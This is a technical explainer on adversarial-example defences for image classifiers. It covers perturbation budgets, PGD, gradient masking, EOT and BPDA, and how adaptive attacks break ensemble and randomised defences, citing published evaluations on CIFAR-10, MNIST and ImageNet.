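# Why adversarial-example defences built on ensembles and randomisation often fail under adaptive attack

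## Adversarial examples, the attacks that test defences, and what makes an attack adaptive

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. Usually the input is a photograph that the classifier had labelled correctly, and the attacker changes its pixel values by amounts a person would barely notice. Papers on the problem in deep neural networks go back to 2013, and proposals for defences followed soon after. Many of those defences either combine several models, so that each compensates for the others' mistakes, or add randomness when the model runs, so that the attacker can't know exactly how it will behave. Such defences have often scored well in their inventors' own tests, then lost most of that score once somebody designed an attack specifically against them.

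### The definition and the perturbation budget

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its true label. An adversarial example is an input $x+\delta$ for which

$$f(x+\delta)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon .$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and $p$ determines how size is measured. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) justifies the limit by assuming that a change this small does not alter what the picture shows, so it should not alter the label. An attacker may seek one particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label (an untargeted attack). Defenders normally report results against untargeted attacks, which are easier to carry out and so harder to resist.

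Most of the results below concern images and the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures the largest change to any single value. A digital image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and software usually divides them by 255 to give values from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change all of these numbers at once, each by up to 8 levels in either direction, or about 3% of the range. CIFAR-10, the most common benchmark in this literature, consists of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, so the attacker has 3,072 numbers to adjust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still treats 8/255 as the standard budget for CIFAR-10. Some papers write this budget as 0.031.

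Other work measures $\delta$ by its Euclidean length, the $\ell_2$ norm, so the budget limits the combined change across the whole picture. A common $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which lets the attacker move a single value through half its range or all 3,072 values by a little over 2 levels each. Robustness figures for the two norms are not comparable.

A real attacker would not keep to a bound set by either norm, and Carlini and colleagues call this kind of bound "highly limited" as a model of actual threats. They defend it as precise enough for scientific work, and argue that a classifier that fails under tiny, measured changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

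### One step of projected gradient descent

An attacker who has the model's weights can find $\delta$ with the same tool that trained the model. Training computes the gradient of a loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights so as to lower it. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. The attacker computes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the pixels, and moves the pixels so as to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard version of this attack popular under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm one step is

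$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L(f(x_t),y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and Proj returns the image to the allowed range.

If a colour value was 100 in the original photograph, a budget of 8 lets it range from 92 to 108. Suppose that after a few steps it is 107 and the gradient there is $+0.003$, so raising the value raises the loss a little. The attack keeps only the sign, $+1$, multiplies it by a step size of 2 levels and adds the result to get 109. That is outside the range, so the projection, which for this norm is clipping, sets the value to 108. A neighbouring value with a gradient of $-40$ also moves by 2 levels, but downwards. The attack can ignore the gradients' magnitudes because each value has its own limit under $\ell_\infty$, so moving one value less would not let another move further. The attack also keeps each value between 0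 and 255, then repeats the process from the new image.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually starts from a random point within the allowed perturbation range. The number of steps varies widely. Mądry and colleagues used 7 for training and 20 for their hardest CIFAR-10 test, while Carlini and colleagues say that 100 to 1,000 steps of size 1 are usually needed. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a related attack, needs less computation because it takes a single step of the maximum allowed size.

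### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is, in principle, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute that for a network of useful size. Even if each CIFAR-10 value is limited to whole numbers, a budget of 8 leaves up to 17 choices for each of 3,072 values, or up to $17^{3072}$ candidate images per photograph. Researchers instead report the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a particular attack. A better attack might succeed on some of those inputs, so the true figure can be lower than the reported one but not higher.

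In the original PGD paper, for example, the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

Differences in attack strength made results from separate papers nearly impossible to compare. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) responded with AutoAttack, a fixed package of four attacks that needs no tuning. They proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence. They ran it on 49 non-randomised models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, with a drop of more than 10 percentage points for 13. Robust accuracy for one of the models by Mądry and colleagues fell from a published 47.04% to 44.04%, a small drop for this set of models.

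### Adversarial training as the baseline

The method behind that model is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. As a formula, it looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that PGD returns. Adversarial training needs more computing, since every update of the weights first requires several steps of attack, and it lowers accuracy on clean images. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

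Adversarial training serves as the baseline because attacks have weakened it but not defeated it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and the attacks could not push its accuracy below what its inventors had claimed. Accuracy under attack has since risen. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 98 CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists at 8/255, all from 2018 to 2024. Their mean robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 53.44%. Their clean accuracy is on average 7.59 points lower than that of ordinarily trained networks with the same or a closely related architecture.

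The best model on the leaderboard has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% accuracy on clean images. It is a large network modified after training with *MeanSparse* (Amini et al., 2024), which sparsifies internal features around their mean values. *MeanSparse* reports 78.21% for the same network under 50 steps of plain PGD, so the gap between a decent attack and a stronger one persists even for the top model.

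A new defence should be more robust than adversarial training when both face equally strong attacks. Combining the two doesn't guarantee a gain. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports many combinations that were less robust than adversarial training alone. The attack used during training worked poorly against the defended model, so the model learned to resist only a weak attack.

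### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what they may change and what they know. Nearly all of these defences are claimed to be robust against a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture, the weights and the full details of the defence. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

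In a randomised defence, the secret key is the random draw. Suppose a defence rotates each image by a random angle between $-10$ and $10$ degrees before classifying it. The attacker knows the range and that all angles are equally likely, but not that the next one will be 3.7 degrees. Carlini and colleagues accept the angle as a fair secret because the defender draws it afresh each time and nobody can extract it by sending queries. A single random vector that the defender adds to every output would not qualify, since an attacker could recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

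With randomness in play, the same input may get the right label on one run and a wrong one on the next, so robust accuracy becomes an expected share. Let $r$ stand for the random draw. The quantity of interest is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \Pr_r\big[f_r(x+\delta)=y\big]\Big].$$

The order of the two inner operations means that the attacker must choose one $\delta$ before the defender draws $r$. An attacker who could see $r$ first would choose a new $\delta$ for each draw, and accuracy would be the same or lower. The difference between the two accuracies is the most that hiding the draw can add, and it is close to zero if a single $\delta$ works for nearly every $r$. In practice, evaluators estimate the probability by running the model repeatedly. Croce and Hein, for example, report the mean of five runs.

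### Adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how the defence works and restricted only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the next attack has to take the change into account. AutoAttack and off-the-shelf PGD do not meet this definition, however strong they are, because their designers tuned them on earlier defences.

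A defender has to show that no attack within the threat model works, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, while an attacker needs only one that does. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust, because the attack may have had a bug, a bad step size or an unsuitable loss. Slow attacks also count if they succeed. Athalye and colleagues point out that a model that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

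Researchers quickly adopted adaptive attacks, with mixed results. Tramèr and colleagues found that almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from three top conferences, most of which had passed their inventors' own adaptive tests, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one using existing techniques. A common failing in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had been adaptive against an earlier defence without considering how the new defence differed. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

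### Gradient masking

PGD uses the model's gradient to find adversarial examples. Under gradient masking, the gradient doesn't lead to them, although they still exist nearby, so measured accuracy rises but the model is as vulnerable as before. Masking tends to leave signs, such as a one-step attack that does better than PGD. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partly, and they sorted the causes of masking into three forms.

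Shattered gradients come from operations that have no derivative or a misleading one. For example, if a defence rounds each colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying, the output stays constant as the input changes, except for sudden jumps. The derivative between jumps is zero, so it gives PGD no direction in which to change the input.

Randomised defences produce stochastic gradients. Each run of the model uses a different random draw and so yields a different gradient, and the gradient from one run may be a poor predictor of the gradient from the next.

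Vanishing or exploding gradients typically appear when a defence runs a network many times in a row, with each output feeding the next input. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the stages, so fifty stages with a derivative of 0.5 give about $10^{-15}$, and fifty with a derivative of 1.5 give more than 600 million. Gradients can also vanish without a long chain. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and co-workers whose raw scores were so large that the probability of the right label rounded to 1 and the gradient to exactly 0. A strong PGD variant with the cross-entropy loss only reduced its accuracy from 81.30% to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the raw scores by a constant made PGD far more effective without changing any of the network's decisions.

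### Getting the gradient back: EOT and BPDA

Against randomness the remedy is to attack the average. Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses the fact that the gradient of an expectation equals the expectation of the gradient, and estimates the latter from $n$ independent draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(f_r(x),y)\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x),y).$$

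Here $L$ is the attacker's loss, as in PGD, and $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are the draws. As a toy example, suppose that for one pixel value the gradient of the loss is $+3$ on half of the draws and $-1$ on the other half. The average is $+1$, so the attacker should raise the value. PGD with one draw per step gets a plus sign half the time and a minus sign half the time, so the value moves up and down with no overall trend. The average over 20 draws is zero or negative only about once in fifty steps. Croce and Hein also use 20 draws in their version of AutoAttack for randomised models. Each step then takes twenty times as much computation, and noisier defences require more draws.

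For shattered gradients Athalye and colleagues introduced the backward pass differentiable approximation, BPDA. Computing a gradient involves a forward pass, which runs the model, and a backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the input. BPDA runs the real defence forwards and substitutes a smooth stand-in for the awkward part on the way back. In the simplest case a defence first cleans the image with some function $g$ and hands the result to an ordinary classifier $f$. A cleaning step should leave most of the picture alone, so $g(x)\approx x$, and its derivative is roughly that of the identity function, namely 1. At a point $\hat x$ this gives

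$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)} .$$

The attacker runs the actual cleaning step on the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to the original. With the rounding defence above, the attacker rounds on the forward pass and treats rounding as the identity function on the backward pass. More generally, if layer $f^i$ of a network is the obstacle, the attacker finds a differentiable function close to $f^i$ and uses it only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute on both passes, the attack was either useless or many times weaker, because it was then attacking a different model. Each BPDA step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps than it would with exact gradients.

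An attacker can combine BPDA with expectation over transformation when a defence is both random and non-differentiable. BPDA also works against many long chains of computation, because the stand-in can skip the chain.

### Fixed ensembles, randomised ensembles and random inputs

The defences that follow use three designs. A fixed ensemble runs several models on every input and always combines their outputs in the same way, such as by averaging or majority vote. A randomised ensemble also has several models but picks one at random to answer each query. The third design uses a single model and randomly changes the input before classifying it, for example by resizing, cropping or adding noise. Some defences instead randomise the inside of the network, which creates the same kind of problem for the attacker.

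A fixed ensemble is used as a defence in the hope that its members will make different mistakes. If five models each get 20% of inputs wrong, independently of one another, a majority vote gets only about 6% wrong. Ordinary mistakes may be roughly independent, but an attacker searches for a $\delta$ that fools several members at once. Adversarial examples also tend to transfer, so one made for a given model often fools another with a different architecture and training data. And an average of differentiable models is itself differentiable, so PGD can attack the whole ensemble as one larger network.

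An attacker can defeat a randomised defence without predicting its random draws. Guo and co-workers, who proposed random image transformations in 2018, called the attacker's lack of access to test-time randomness "particularly crucial in developing strong defenses" (quoted by Athalye and colleagues). But the attacker only needs an input that the model gets wrong on most draws, which is what EOT searches for. Even a huge number of possible draws may not help the defender much because, as Carlini and colleagues observe, an example that works across a moderate number of draws will often work across the rest.

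Randomisation can still improve robustness. Take a randomised ensemble of two models, each with an even chance of answering. If some allowed $\delta$ fools both, robust accuracy on that input is zero and randomisation doesn't help. If every allowed $\delta$ fools at most one of them, an attack succeeds at most 50% of the time, even when each model on its own is easy to fool. The benefit therefore depends on whether the models share adversarial examples, and designers of ensembles have tried hard to train models that don't.

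## Ensembles of fixed models: combined detectors and models trained to disagree

By 2017 attackers had broken many single defences, and combining several was a natural response. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combinations. Xu and co-workers had designed the first, feature squeezing, as a combination, as had Abbasi and Gagné with the second, an ensemble called specialists+1. He, Wei and colleagues assembled the third themselves from unrelated detectors. All three are fixed ensembles that can reject an input as suspicious, so the attacker has to obtain a wrong label without the input being rejected.

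The attack has no perturbation budget. It looks for the smallest $\delta$ that works, by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot J\big(f(x+\delta),y\big),$$

where $J$ is a penalty that shrinks as the classifier approaches the mistake the attacker wants and $c$ sets how much that matters relative to size. With no cap on size, a high success rate is unsurprising. The number to look at is the $\ell_2$ distortion, compared with what it takes to fool an undefended model. He and colleagues drew 100 test images at random for each dataset and discarded those that the model already got wrong.

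### Three combined defences

Feature squeezing runs the classifier on three versions of an image: the original, a copy with fewer colour levels, and a copy smoothed with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Reducing the colour levels should erase tiny changes to many pixels, and the filter should erase large changes to a few. The three versions of an ordinary photograph should therefore get similar class probabilities, so the system flags an image if any two sets of probabilities differ by more than a threshold. Xu and co-workers reported 99.74% detection accuracy against attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

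He and colleagues ran their optimiser on the original and smoothed versions together, weighting the two gradients equally. Rounding colours destroys the gradient, so they left the colour-reduced version out of the gradient and only checked the results against the complete detector. The attack succeeded on every image. On MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digits, the average distortion was 4.76, against 3.86 for beating colour reduction alone and 1.38 with no defence. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.601, against 0.945 for colour reduction alone and 0.214 with no defence. The adversarial CIFAR-10 images also had a lower average detection score than the untouched photographs (0.168 against 0.225), so lowering the threshold would not have fixed the detector.

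Surprisingly, the combined detector on CIFAR-10 took less distortion to beat than colour reduction alone. An image that passes the combined detector will nearly always fool the colour-reduced version too, so 0.945 can't be the smallest distortion that beats colour reduction; the attack on that component was just worse at finding small distortions. Distortions found this way are upper bounds on what an attacker needs, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure.

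He and colleagues call all of these distortions small. That is fair for CIFAR-10, where 0.601 spread evenly is about 1% of the range per colour value, but generous for MNIST, where 4.76 is 17% per pixel. Feature squeezing nearly tripled the distortion needed on CIFAR-10, but the combination added little or nothing to its strongest component.

Specialists+1 combines networks trained on different sets of classes. For each class, Abbasi and Gagné listed the classes it was most often mistaken for under a one-step attack. They trained one specialist network on those classes, another on all the rest, and a generalist on everything, which makes 21 networks for ten digits. If the generalist and every specialist that covers a class all choose that class, the system outputs it. Otherwise all the networks vote, and a divided vote is treated as a sign of attack. Abbasi and Gagné assumed that no single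 image could fool the generalist and all the relevant specialists at once.

He and colleagues made that the attacker's objective. They picked a wrong label $t$ at random for each image and minimised

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\sum_{m:\,t\in U_m}J\big(f_m(x+\delta),t\big),$$

where $U_m$ is the set of labels that network $m$ covers. The attack again succeeded on every image, with a unanimous vote for the wrong label each time. The average distortion was 2.50, which is 81.2% more than for a single network. Part of the increase probably comes from the harder goal, since the comparison figure appears to be the 1.38 from the untargeted attack. For the 33 images whose target was one of the commonly confused classes, the average was only 1.86. These were the confusions that Abbasi and Gagné had built the specialists to catch.

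The third combination used three detectors on CIFAR-10. Gong and co-workers had trained a network to tell clean images from adversarial ones, and Metzen and co-workers had trained a similar network on the classifier's inner layers. Feinman and co-workers had measured how close an input's final hidden features lie to those of the training data. The system rejects an image if any detector objects. To attack it, He and colleagues defined a new classifier $g$ that has the original $N$ classes plus one for rejected images:

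$$g_i(x)=f_i(x)\ \text{ for } i\le N,\qquad g_{N+1}(x)=\big(D(x)+1\big)\max_j f_j(x).$$

Here $f_i$ is the raw score for class $i$, and $D$ is the largest of the three detector outputs, which is positive when at least one detector flags the image. When $D$ is positive, the extra class's score is the top raw score multiplied by more than 1, so $g$ chooses the extra class. Any image that $g$ puts into a wrong ordinary class has therefore fooled the classifier and all three detectors. The distortion needed rose from 0.11 to 0.18, still far too little for a person to notice.

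### One larger network

All three attacks work because a fixed ensemble is, to the attacker, just one larger network. Take the most common way of combining members, averaging, and let $p_m(x)$ be the probability that member $m$ of $M$ gives to the right label. The attacker's gradient for the whole ensemble is

$$\nabla_x\Big[-\log\frac1M\sum_{m}p_m(x)\Big]=\sum_m\frac{p_m(x)}{\sum_k p_k(x)}\,\nabla_x\big[-\log p_m(x)\big].$$

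This is a weighted average of the gradients from attacking each member separately. If three members assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to the correct label, their weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the attack puts the most weight on the member that is still most confident in the correct label.

The attacker may not need to fool most of the members. Suppose two of the three give 55% to the right label and 45% to one wrong label, while the third gives them 5% and 95%. Two members are correct, but the averages are 38% for the right label and 62% for the wrong one.

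Ensembles are often hard to attack even when they are differentiable. *MORA* (2022) attributes this to the way ensembles average their outputs and to training that makes the members' gradients point in different directions, so that following the sum of the gradients may make little progress against any member. Its attack reweights the members as it runs, favouring those whose change would do most to flip the ensemble's decision. Most of the ensemble defences it tests have close to 0% robust accuracy against this attack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.02.

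### Transfer and shared adversarial examples

He et al. suspected that the combined detectors were easy to beat because adversarial examples transferred between them, so they built examples against each detector separately and tried them on the other two. Examples made against the Gong detector got past the Feinman detector 96% of the time, and those made against the Metzen detector did so 92% of the time, so the Feinman detector added almost nothing to the combination. Between the Gong and Metzen detectors, the rates were 43% and 51%. Examples made against the Feinman detector got past the other two only 21% and 18% of the time.

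Much of the later work on ensembles tries to push figures like 18% lower by training the members to be "diverse" in some sense, then shows that adversarial examples transfer poorly between them. Poor transfer does not establish that the ensemble is robust, because a transfer test only checks whether one $\delta$ per image, found without regard for the second model, also fools that model. The attacker needs only one $\delta$ in the allowed range that fools both models, and can search for it directly.

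Low transfer between models doesn't rule out a shared adversarial example, even when the input is just two numbers. Suppose model A makes a mistake once the first number rises by $0.6\epsilon$, and model B once the second number does. An attack on A alone changes only the first number, because A's gradient for the second is zero, so its examples never fool B. Attacks on B never fool A for the same reason. Transfer is zero and the two gradients are at right angles, yet raising both numbers by $\epsilon$ stays within the $\ell_\infty$ budget and fools both models. Low transfer stops an attacker who targets only one model, but the robustness of a fixed ensemble depends on whether a shared adversarial example exists.

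### Diversity training

The best-known attempt to train members that disagree is adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, introduced. They did not want the members to disagree about the right answer, because that would cost accuracy. They wanted disagreement about the wrong ones. If one member's second choice for a cat is a dog and another's is a truck, they reasoned, an image altered to look like a dog to one member should be less likely to fool the other. The members train together to minimise

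$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}L\big(f_m(x),y\big)\;-\;\alpha\,H\big(\bar f(x)\big)\;-\;\beta\,\log\det\big(V^\top V\big).$$

The first term is the members' ordinary cross-entropy. $H$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction $\bar f$, and this entropy is larger when the probabilities are more evenly spread. $V$ has one column per member, which holds that member's probabilities for the wrong labels, scaled to length 1. The determinant is the squared volume that these columns span. For two members, the determinant equals $\sin^2$ of the angle between the columns, so it is 0 if both put all their wrong-label probability on "dog" and 1 if one puts it all on "dog" and the other on "truck". The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the last two terms.

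The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong labels. Pang and colleagues prove that without it ($\alpha=0$), the optimum is for every member to assign the correct label a probability of 1, exactly as if there were no diversity term. This is because the determinant depends only on the angles between the columns, not on how much probability the wrong labels get, so cross-entropy can push that probability to zero.

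However, the objective only controls the members' answers on training images, not on the perturbed inputs $x+\delta$. Members can have orthogonal second choices on a clean photograph and still all move towards "dog" under the same perturbation.

Tramèr and colleagues found two odd results in the original evaluation. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.02, the diverse ensemble scored 30.4%, above the 27.8% of a strong adversarially trained model, even though the ensemble was not trained on adversarial examples. PGD was also less effective than the basic iterative method, which is the same attack started from the original image instead of a random point nearby. Pang and colleagues had used 10 steps of size $\epsilon/10$, so no pixel value could move more than $\epsilon$ from its starting point. This probably explains the second result, because a value that starts near one end of the allowed range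 must move almost $2\epsilon$ to reach the other end. Pang and colleagues reported many attacks, but three were close variants of PGD with the same settings, so they were likely to fail together.

Tramèr and colleagues then took the strongest released ensemble, with ResNet-20 networks as members, and attacked it at a budget of 0.01, or about two and a half levels out of 255. They made one change after another:

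| Change to the attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
| Step size three times larger | 26% |
| 50 iterations instead of 10 | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack on the images that survived | 5% |
| The same attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Increasing the number of PGD iterations to 250 removed nearly half of the reported accuracy. Further iterations made no difference, which suggested that PGD had converged, and the last few images needed a different kind of search. The attack by Brendel and Bethge starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. PGD works outwards from the original, so the two attacks tend to fail on different images.

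None of these changes exploits a feature specific to diversity training. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this, because the defence alters only the training objective and has no obvious way of masking gradients. The original result was wrong because the attacks stopped too early.

### Error-correcting codes

Verma and Swami (2019) made the networks in their ensemble differ by giving them different tasks. Each class gets a codeword, a string of $M$ zeros and ones, and network $i$ learns to output the $i$th digit of the codeword for the picture's class. One network might have to separate cats, ships and frogs from everything else, while another separates ships, dogs and trucks. At test time the system collects the $M$ outputs and returns the class whose codeword is closest. Four networks are enough to give ten classes distinct codewords, and any more provide redundancy. If every two codewords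 differ in at least five places, the system still finds the right class when two networks are wrong. Such a code works well against random errors, but whether it stops an attacker depends on how hard it is to make three or more networks fail together.

Verma and Swami reported 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure is impossible, because a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same flat mid-grey, and no classifier can score more than about 10% on ten classes when all the images are identical. They took the fall in accuracy as the budget grew as evidence of "genuine robustness", but the curve should have made them suspect the attack.

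Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code. It passed each network's raw score through a sigmoid function, which maps it to the range from 0 to 1. It then took the logarithm of the combined result and applied softmax to get class probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss took another logarithm. These steps would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds the sigmoid of 20 to exactly 1, and the usual formula for the sigmoid's derivative, $s(1-s)$, then gives 0. At the other extreme, the output can round to 0, which has no finite logarithm. PGD gets no usable gradient in either case.

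Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the logarithm for the attack, and replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on the gap between the raw scores of the right label and its closest rival. This brought accuracy below 20% at a perturbation limit of 0.031. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels five times, from different random starts, and counted the attack as successful if any intermediate image fooled the ensemble. With these 45 runs of 100 steps per image, accuracy fell below 5%. They describe the repeated runs as tricks that each lower accuracy by a few percentage points, but here the runs removed about three quarters of the remaining accuracy.

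### Mixed precision and a majority vote

Sen and co-workers proposed EMPIR in 2020. It takes a majority vote among three networks that differ in numerical precision. One is an ordinary network, another stores its weights in 4 bits and its activations (the values passed between layers) in 2 bits, and the last uses 2 bits for both. Low precision requires rounding inside the network, which is a plausible source of shattered gradients, and the majority vote has no useful gradient either.

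Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three members' probabilities, kept the smooth substitute for rounding from the defence's code, and ran 100 steps of PGD. They knew that the loss was not consistent, meaning that a higher value did not always mean a stronger attack. For example, an image that narrowly fools two members fools the majority vote, but its loss may be low if the third member remains confident in the correct class. They planned to design a better attack if this one failed, but it reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031.

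The original evaluation reported 13.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.1 after 40 steps of PGD. Any perturbation allowed at 0.031 is also allowed at 0.1, so the 1.5% accuracy found at 0.031 is an upper limit on the true accuracy at 0.1. The original attack therefore overstated accuracy by at least 12 percentage points, because it missed adversarial examples that exist even within a budget less than a third as large.

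### Members trained on transformed images

Another way to make an ensemble's members differ is to train each on a different version of the data. One such defence trained 72 networks, each on data altered by a different transformation, such as flips, rotations, cartoon filters or JPEG compression. Its inventors reported strong robustness even against attackers with full knowledge of the defence. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, asked whether this robustness came from the transformations or from the number of networks.

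The evaluation began with the 14 transformations that can be undone exactly, all of them shifts, flips and right-angle rotations. For these, an attacker can transform an image, attack the matching network and then reverse the transformation. On MNIST, an average of 59.71% of the examples that PGD made this way at a budget of 0.3 also fooled another member of the ensemble. Examples made against the network trained on digits shifted to the top left transferred most often, at 76.84%.

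Fooling one member was often enough to fool the ensemble. PGD against a single member cut the ensemble's accuracy from 98.81% to 32.64% on average, and to around 15% when that member was the top-left one. Attacking a network outside the ensemble, trained on the original digits, worked about as well as attacking the average member. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which look for the smallest possible change, hardly transferred. But when Liao and colleagues combined the perturbations found for all the members, the ensemble's accuracy fell to about 20% with DeepFool and about 70% with the Carlini and Wagner attack.

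With the 58 irreversible transformations, accuracy under PGD was around 50%, about 10 points higher than with the reversible ones. Adding more of these networks made little difference. Liao and colleagues conclude that any robustness comes from the irreversible transformations and that extra networks bring no further gain.

Even the 10-point difference is doubtful, because Liao and colleagues tested the irreversible ensembles only with transferred examples. They saw no way to carry a perturbation back through the transformation to the original image. Backward pass differentiable approximation is designed for that situation, and a direct attack using it might well have removed the difference. The result on reversible transformations is also worse for the defence because MNIST is the easiest dataset in this literature.

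### Adversarially trained members

None of these defences relied on adversarial training. Pang and colleagues had argued from the start that diversity could be added to it, and most later ensembles have combined the two. On security data, *CARE* (2024) reports that an adaptive attack easily defeats a simple ensemble, while an ensemble with adversarial training and carefully optimised weights for its members resists. In network-intrusion detection, *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) found attack success rates of 0.56 for undefended models, 0.25 for adversarially trained ones and 0.03 for an adversarially trained ensemble. All of those attacks were transferred, however, so the 0.03 is weak evidence of how the ensemble would perform against an attacker who targets it directly.

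The image results are more informative. *Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of training an ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, all with adversarial training. Under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.031, the ensemble with Pang and colleagues' diversity term kept 36.05% accuracy, and DVERGE, which trains each member on the weaknesses of the others, kept 44.27%. Without adversarial training, an ensemble with Pang and colleagues' term had fallen to 0% at a third of that budget. The attacks were different, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

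Li and colleagues' own method, collaborative ensemble adversarial training, reached 51.75%, with 85.74% on clean images. When training member A, it gives more weight to the images where members B and C differ most in the probability they give to the right label. The reasoning is that A has the deciding influence when one of B and C is right and the other is wrong. The method does not try to make the members disagree. The same weighting also improved the older methods, raising the ensemble with the diversity term from 36.05% to 42.97%. Using networks of different depths or adding a fourth member gained another 1 to 1.5 points.

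A standard attack does not remove the robustness of these ensembles, and the objection that ensembles of weak defences stay weak does not apply because their members are not weak. It is less clear how much the ensemble adds. When Li and colleagues removed their additions and trained the three networks only on adversarial examples made against the whole ensemble, accuracy was 56.36% under 20 steps of PGD. The complete method reached 59.25%, and the weighting by disagreement accounted for less than 1 point of the difference. The ensemble with the diversity term scored 45.98% in the same test, but its training settings differed in other ways, so the diversity term may not be the cause of the lower score.

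AutoAttack is also not adapted to ensembles, and *MORA* suggests that an attack that reweights the members would lower these figures somewhat. A collapse to zero seems unlikely, since 51.75% is well within the range of single adversarially trained networks, most of them much larger than a ResNet-20. Li and colleagues do not compare the ensemble with one adversarially trained network of the same total size, which would show whether three networks are worth having.

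## Random resizing, random pruning and random image transformations: the defences of 2018

The 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted three defences that make random choices at test time instead of combining fixed models. The first randomly changes the size and position of the image, the second randomly switches off units inside the network, and the third rebuilds the image from a random half of its pixels or from pieces of other photographs. Athalye and colleagues attacked all three the same year and reported 0% accuracy for each, although one of those results came from attacking a faulty copy of the defence.

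### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, put two random steps in front of ordinary classifiers for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The first step resizes a 299 by 299 pixel image to $r$ by $r$ pixels, with $r$ drawn from 299 to 330. The second places the result at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame and fills the rest with zeros. An image of side $r$ fits into the frame in $(332-r)^2$ ways, which gives

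$$\sum_{r=299}^{330}(332-r)^2=12{,}528$$

possible patterns. The classifier needs no retraining. On 5,000 images that all the tested networks had classified correctly, accuracy with the random steps was still between 97.3% and 99.3%. Xie and colleagues expected iterative attacks to overfit to the exact network they target, so that a slight shift or change of scale would spoil the perturbation.

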